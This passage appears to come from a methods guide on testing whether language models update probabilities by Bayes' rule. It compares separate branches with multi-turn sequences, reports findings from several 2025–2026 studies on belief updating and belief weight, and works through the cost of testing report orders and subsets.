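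Evaluators should use the change in log-odds to test whether a language model follows Bayes' rule, and the change as a share of the room left to move to test Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. In the belief-adjustment model, a supporting report of a given strength always closes the same fraction of the distance to certainty, so the change in log-odds varies with the starting belief. Reporting the plain change in points as well lets readers see how much the correction has altered the result.

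Both corrections magnify noise near the ends of the scale. A change from 50% to 51% uses 2% of the room and adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a change from 98% to 99% uses half the room and adds 0.70. Many models' answers vary by more than a point from run to run, so either change can be noise. Log-odds also require a cap for answers of 100%, and the choice of cap affects the result. A move from 50% to 100% counts as 4.6 units of log-odds with a cap of 99%, but 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%. Averaging the repeated answers before converting them makes extreme values rarer, and running the analysis with two caps shows whether the conclusion depends on the cap.

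No correction can recover an update that the model had no way to express, such as a rise from 100%. This is one reason to pair a supporting report with an opposing one, since the model still has plenty of room to lower its stated belief. Pairing doesn't remove the compression of updates near 100%, though. For two reports with likelihood ratios of 3 and one third, Jhang's measure gives a perfect reasoner 25 points from a starting belief of 50% but only 6 from a starting belief of 95%.

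Forced choices are worse in this respect because they have only two values. In Zhang and colleagues' record swap, the models had to name one cabinet, and those run on the researchers' own machines answered without random sampling. Such a model changes its choice if its preference for one cabinet drops from 51% to 49%, but not if it drops from 90% to 60%. The effect of 0 points in Qwen3.8-27B therefore shows that the records never determined its choice, but they may still have changed how strongly it preferred one cabinet. Reading the token probabilities of the two options in each branch would reveal such a change.

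## What separate branches miss, and how branches and sequences can be combined

The branches in the warehouse example start from a case file that nobody has yet discussed with the model, but most people who use chatbots add information and ask questions as a conversation goes on. The argument for sequential designs is that some errors arise only over many turns, so a single-turn test can miss them.

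### Whether a test needs turns

A model receives evidence over many turns in conversations and when it searches the web step by step as an agent. In other uses it receives all the evidence at once, as when a bank gives it a complete set of documents and asks for one forecast. The bank can test the model the same way, with everything in a single context.

There is good evidence that some errors occur only in conversations with several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban's team studied why older models did worse when a task was split across several messages. The models guessed at missing details, attempted a full solution too early and then relied on it too much. A model that receives the whole task at once has no early attempt to rely on, so a test with one message can't produce this error.

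*Lost with a Map* (2026) describes a problem that takes several turns to appear. Suppose a witness says that the alarm went off at nine, then corrects this to ten. The study gave models corrections like this, hid either the old mention or the new one, and measured how much the model's preference between the two values changed. Right after the correction, the new mention had more influence in all eight models. Four turns later, the old mention had more influence in four models, and the other four showed no clear difference. An old value can keep some influence without changing the answer, but an evaluator who tested the models only right after the correction would have missed this shift.

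Branches from a fresh case file can miss errors like these because they contain no early attempt and no correction. The evaluator can still use branches by starting them all from the same saved conversation.

### What final answers can hide

Samanta and colleagues built BayesBench to record a model's belief after each piece of evidence instead of only at the end. They tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks. Two have an exact Bayesian answer at every turn.

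In the simpler of these two, the model sees 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias was equally probable at the start, the correct probability of heads after $t$ tosses with $h$ heads is $(h+1)/(t+2)$. The models' beliefs usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too close to 0% or 100%.

The larger models' apparent overconfidence may come from how the question was asked. The researchers asked the model to predict the next toss with a single letter, and treated the probability it gave the letter for heads as its belief that the coin would land heads. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best guess is always heads. A model that puts nearly all its probability on that letter may therefore be guessing well, and might still give 75% if asked for a probability. Li and colleagues treat such one-letter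 answers as decisions and measure them separately from the model's estimate.

In the other task with an exact answer, the model reads 50 ratings by one user, identifies which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of a further item. Measured against the Bayesian answer, the largest Llama put less probability in the wrong place than the smallest for the type (45% compared with 61%), but more for the rating (53% compared with 28%). Some gap was inevitable, because the models saw only the average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. The answers were again single letters, so good guesses may look like overconfidence.

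The strongest argument for recording every turn comes from a task with no exact answer. The task uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one condition, the model read each post in parts, with neutral acknowledgments in between. In the other, a second model played the poster, and the model under test replied as an adviser after each part. After every part, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the poster being at fault, but did not keep the question they used to measure it in the conversation.

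The models blamed posters less when advising them, especially in the early turns. Larger models reduced this bias as stronger evidence arrived, but a real user would already have received the early advice. By the end, the conversation had raised the error in cases where the forum blamed the poster and lowered it in the others. The average over all cases changed clearly in only two of the seven models, so an evaluator who saw only that average would conclude that the conversation made little difference. When posters who were at fault blamed themselves, 6 to 20% of the models' replies argued against the blame, compared with at most 5% when the posters wrote in other styles.

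### Updates that shrink as a game goes on

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared updates by Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with Bayes' rule, round by round, in three games. They asked the models for their beliefs and trained a simple program to read the same information from the models' internal activations. The program's readings are not beliefs in the sense used here, but they showed the same decline.

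In the simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time in every round, and the opponent follows one of two fixed strategies. Suppose one strategy plays A 80% of the time and the other plays it 40% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is using the first strategy double, in round 15 just as in round 1. A perfect reasoner's updates, measured in log-odds, therefore don't shrink as the game goes on.

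The models' updates agreed less and less with Bayes' rule in both readings. Sobotka and colleagues measured this agreement using the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation that Imran and colleagues used. For the activations, the coefficient dropped below half its starting value by round 10 of this game and by the third turn of the other two, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden player. The updates also got smaller. Those read from Llama's activations began at about the correct size and later became too small.

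Branches that each add one move to an empty history would have measured only the early updates, which were nearly right for Llama, and would have missed the failure that appeared later in the sequence.

It did not reveal why agreement fell. Each prompt listed the full history, so later prompts were longer and contained more moves by the model's own side. Moves in the middle may also count for less. In round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to read from Llama's activations, and the middle ones were the hardest. Beliefs should also get closer to certainty as moves accumulate, and log-odds magnify noise near certainty, which may explain part of the fall.

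### Finding which part of a sequence caused an error

A sequence can show that something went wrong, but usually not which part of the sequence caused it, because each turn changes several things at once. When models became more lenient towards the Reddit posters, the conversation contained both their own earlier replies and a second model's rewording of the facts, and either could have caused the leniency.

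Extra conditions can narrow down the cause. In the coin task, Qwen 2.5 3B did worse when the tosses arrived one per message than when they all arrived in a single message. Its earlier answers couldn't have caused this, because Samanta and colleagues had filled in every intermediate reply with "Noted." When they varied the number of tosses per message, the average distance from the Bayesian answer was 26.4 points with one toss, 15.3 with ten, and 18.2 with all 100. Ten tosses per message therefore worked better than a single message, and they conclude that the problem came from how the short items were split up, not from the use of turns.

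*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses similar conditions with models that search a collection of documents before they answer. One condition adds a final message that restates everything the user has said, and another repeats all the earlier pieces in every message. Both should restore performance if the only problem is that information arrives in pieces. On tasks without document search, such restatements had helped but had not fully restored performance. With document search, they recovered most of the loss and sometimes all of it, provided that the restated message also worked well as a search query. Some of the loss therefore came from poor searches, which an evaluator with only the original conversations might have mistaken for poor handling of earlier turns.

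### Equal answers held with different firmness

An evaluator can also give the model earlier text to set up a belief, then branch from that point. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) call a version of this method forked futures. They save the model's internal state after it has read a text and only then choose the next task, so the task can't affect how the model reads the text. The model may give the same answer from two saved states but still respond differently to a later task.

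Li and colleagues used this method in their coin experiments. The model read the old tosses either as a written-out record or as a summary of the counts. They define a belief's weight as the number of new tosses it is worth.

To measure the weight, they vary the proportion of heads in the old evidence, $\pi$, and in the new evidence, $\kappa$, and fit the model's final estimate $p$ with the equation

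$$p=c+a\pi+S\kappa.$$

Here $a$ is the remaining influence of the old evidence, $S$ is the influence of the new evidence, and $c$ is a constant. With $m$ new tosses, the weight is

$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

For a perfect reasoner who has seen $n$ old tosses and started with every bias equally probable, $a=n/(n+m+2)$ and $S=m/(n+m+2)$, so the weight is exactly $n$. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is 0.78 and $S$ is 0.195, which gives a weight of 64. If a model had an $a$ of 0.5 and an $S$ of 0.4, the weight would be 20, and the model would be treating the 64 old tosses as if they were 20. Because the weight uses a ratio, it also stays the same if a model compresses all its answers towards 50%, which shrinks $a$ and $S$ by the same factor.

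The table shows how much weight nine open models gave to 64 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and when asked for the probability that the next toss is heads. The correct weight is 64 in every case.

| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
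| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | No valid reading | No valid reading | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Llama's first figure is not very informative, because the record hardly affected its estimate under that question. Elsewhere, the errors go in both directions, and changing the question can reverse them. Qwen3-32B gave the same summary twice the correct weight under one question and two thirds of the correct weight under the other, so no fixed correction would work for both.

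Li and colleagues matched records and summaries on a model's current estimate, then followed each with sixteen tosses that were either 75% or 25% heads. A perfect reasoner's estimates after these two endings should differ by about 10 points. Qwen3-8B's estimates differed by 12 points after a record and 26 after a summary, while Qwen3.8-27B's differed by 11 points after a record and only 4 after a summary. An evaluator who checked only the estimates before the new tosses would have found no difference between the record and the summary in either model.

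Leading models did much better on the same test. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 66, whether the tosses were presented as a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol gave them a weight of 67 to 72 as a record but only 39 to 49 as a summary. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, and it may account for Claude's result, since reasoning also corrected the weight that the open models gave to the evidence.

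When a source stated the probability of heads without citing any tosses, the statement had only as much weight in these three models as 0.7 to 2.1 tosses. That may be sensible for a source that is sometimes wrong, but it could cause trouble in a test that carries an estimate forward, because the model may largely discard that estimate after one new report.

The layout of the new evidence matters too. Here the measure was the token probability of heads as the next outcome. The correct slope for sixteen new tosses after a record of 64 was about 0.20. When the new tosses started on their own line, the slope was 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 in Qwen3-8B. When they continued the record's line, it was 0.00 in Llama and 0.08 in Qwen. If an evaluator adds report A as a new paragraph and report B to the end of an existing one, the two branches may differ because of layout alone.

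The correct weight for new evidence is known in the coin example but not in the warehouse fire example. If a model reaches 50% from each of two different files, it may be right to update those beliefs differently after reading the guard's report, so a difference shows only that the two beliefs aren't interchangeable.

### Branching at every step

The same method works at each point in a sequence. The evaluator saves the conversation after every turn and makes two copies. The evaluator adds a test report to one copy and a neutral document to the other, then asks for a probability in both. The evaluator then discards the copies and continues the main conversation, which never contains the test report or the extra questions.

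The difference between the two copies is the effect of the test report at that turn. If the test report raises the log-odds by 1.1 at the start and by 0.4 after four turns, the model's response has weakened. A four-turn conversation can branch at five points, so the design needs ten conditions as well as the main conversation. The evaluator should repeat the procedure with several main conversations, because the model's replies vary and a single history may be unusual.

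The best test report is one that should count equally at every turn, such as another A in the repeated game, which always has the same likelihood ratio. An evaluator could add an A after 1, 5 and 10 rounds to see how the response changes. In another copy, the evaluator could replace the first ten rounds with neutral text of the same length. If the A has its full effect there, length alone does not explain a weak response after ten real rounds. The cause could still be the opponent's earlier moves, the moves made by the model's own side, or how close the model already was to certainty.

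### Separating earlier evidence from earlier answers

Suppose report B multiplies the model's odds by 3 in a separate branch, but by only 1.5 in a running conversation where the model has already read report A and answered 75%. Either report A or the answer could have reduced the effect of B. Showing or hiding the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, tests only whether the answer reduced it. To test report A's influence as well, the evaluator also has to compare runs with and without report A.

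This gives four combinations, each close to one of the four designs. In each combination, the evaluator asks for a probability once with report B and once with a neutral document instead. The earlier answer appears as a line saying that the model's previous estimate was 75%, worded the same way whether or not report A is present. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Report A | Earlier answer | Closest design | With neutral document | With report B | Change in log-odds |
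|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Hidden | Separate branches | 50% | 75.0% | 1.10 |
| Present | Hidden | Cumulative context | 75% | 88.2% | 0.92 |
| Absent | Shown | Carried-forward estimate | 75% | 84.4% | 0.59 |
| Present | Shown | Running conversation | 75% | 81.8% | 0.41 |

Including report A reduces the effect of report B by 0.18, whether the earlier answer is hidden (from 1.10 to 0.92) or shown (from 0.59 to 0.41). Showing the earlier answer reduces the effect of report B by 0.51, with or without report A. Together, the two changes reduce it by 0.69, and about three quarters of that reduction comes from showing the earlier answer.

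The reduction of 0.18 may be correct, because B can be weaker evidence once A is known. The effect of the earlier answer is harder to defend when the model can see report A, because the answer then adds no information. The gap between 88.2% and 81.8% is therefore path dependence.

The two effects won't always add up this neatly. If the model in the last row had answered 86.8%, showing the earlier answer would have reduced B's effect by only 0.13 with report A in view, but by 0.51 without it. The model would be relying on its earlier answer mainly when it couldn't see the evidence behind that answer, which is fairly sensible. In that case, no single percentage describes how much of the total reduction comes from the earlier answer, and the evaluator should report all four results.

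Measuring this kind of interaction as precisely as a single update takes four times as many answers per condition. An update is the difference between two averages, while the interaction is calculated from all eight, so its standard error is twice as large with the same number of answers.

### Orders, subsets and their costs

In this table, report A always comes before report B. To test whether order matters, the evaluator puts the same reports in one context in different orders and compares the final answers. Four reports have 24 possible orders. Igoe and colleagues ran a limited version of this test by moving one strong result to different positions in a list.

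A few well-chosen orders can replace the full set. Multiple-choice questions pose a similar problem, because models may favour an option for its position. Samanta and colleagues rotated the options, so five options needed five versions instead of 120. They prove that averaging over the rotations cancels the bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability.

Rotation is less suitable for reports, because a report can also affect how the model reads the next one. In the rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, report B comes straight after report A three times out of four. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are better because each report still appears once in every position but also comes directly after every other report exactly once. The average over these orders estimates the typical answer, and the differences between them show path dependence.

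A small set of orders can still miss the largest effect. If the evaluator expects strong evidence to matter more when it comes first, it makes sense to include one order that begins with the strongest report and one that ends with it. Lei and Cooper chose their points on a curve in a similar way.

The evaluator has to test subsets of the reports to learn whether they overlap or complete each other. Changing the order can't show this, because every order contains all the reports. Four reports have 16 subsets, including the case file alone and all four reports together. Testing pairs would distinguish an insurer's letter that reprints the electrician's finding from an independent report, and testing larger subsets would reveal combinations that matter only when three or four reports are present.

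If the order of the four reports in the text makes no difference, the 16 subsets also cover every step of all 24 sequences in which each new report is added to the earlier ones. The sequence C, A, D, B, for example, passes through the subsets with C alone, with A and C, with A, C and D, and with all four. If order does matter, each of the 65 possible ordered lists, counting the empty one, needs its own text.

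The table compares the number of conditions in each design.

| Design | For $n$ reports | 4 reports | 6 reports | 10 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and one branch per report | $n+1$ | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Baseline, single reports and pairs | $1+n+n(n-1)/2$ | 11 | 22 | 56 |
| All subsets | $2^n$ | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| All orders of the full set | $n!$ | 24 | 720 | 3,628,800 |

With 25 answers per condition, four reports take 125 calls for a baseline and separate branches, 400 for all subsets and 600 for all orders. The amount of report text differs even more, because every order contains all four reports. One pass through the branches includes 4 reports in total, counting repeats, compared with 32 for the subsets and 96 for the orders. Every condition also includes the case file. Running all 24 orders as conversations, with a question before the first report and after each one, takes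 120 answers per pass instead of 24.

An evaluator can start with five conditions, the baseline and each of the four reports alone, and add others as the results require. A sixth condition, with all four reports in one context, tests whether the separate updates predict the combined one. Suppose the baseline is 10% and each report multiplies the odds by 3 in its own branch. If the reports are independent given the cause, a perfect reasoner will answer 90% after reading all four. A model that answers 80% may have noticed an overlap between reports, or it may respond less to each report when others are present. Testing the six possible pairs of reports would help show which combinations produce the shortfall. If the model answers 90%, the reports may not interact, or several interactions may cancel out.

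A seventh condition presents the same four reports in the same order, but as a running conversation. If its final answer is 70% instead of 80%, the intermediate questions, the model's earlier answers or the division into messages must have lowered it. Repeating the conversation with "Noted." in place of the model's answers would show how much of the 10-point drop comes from those answers.
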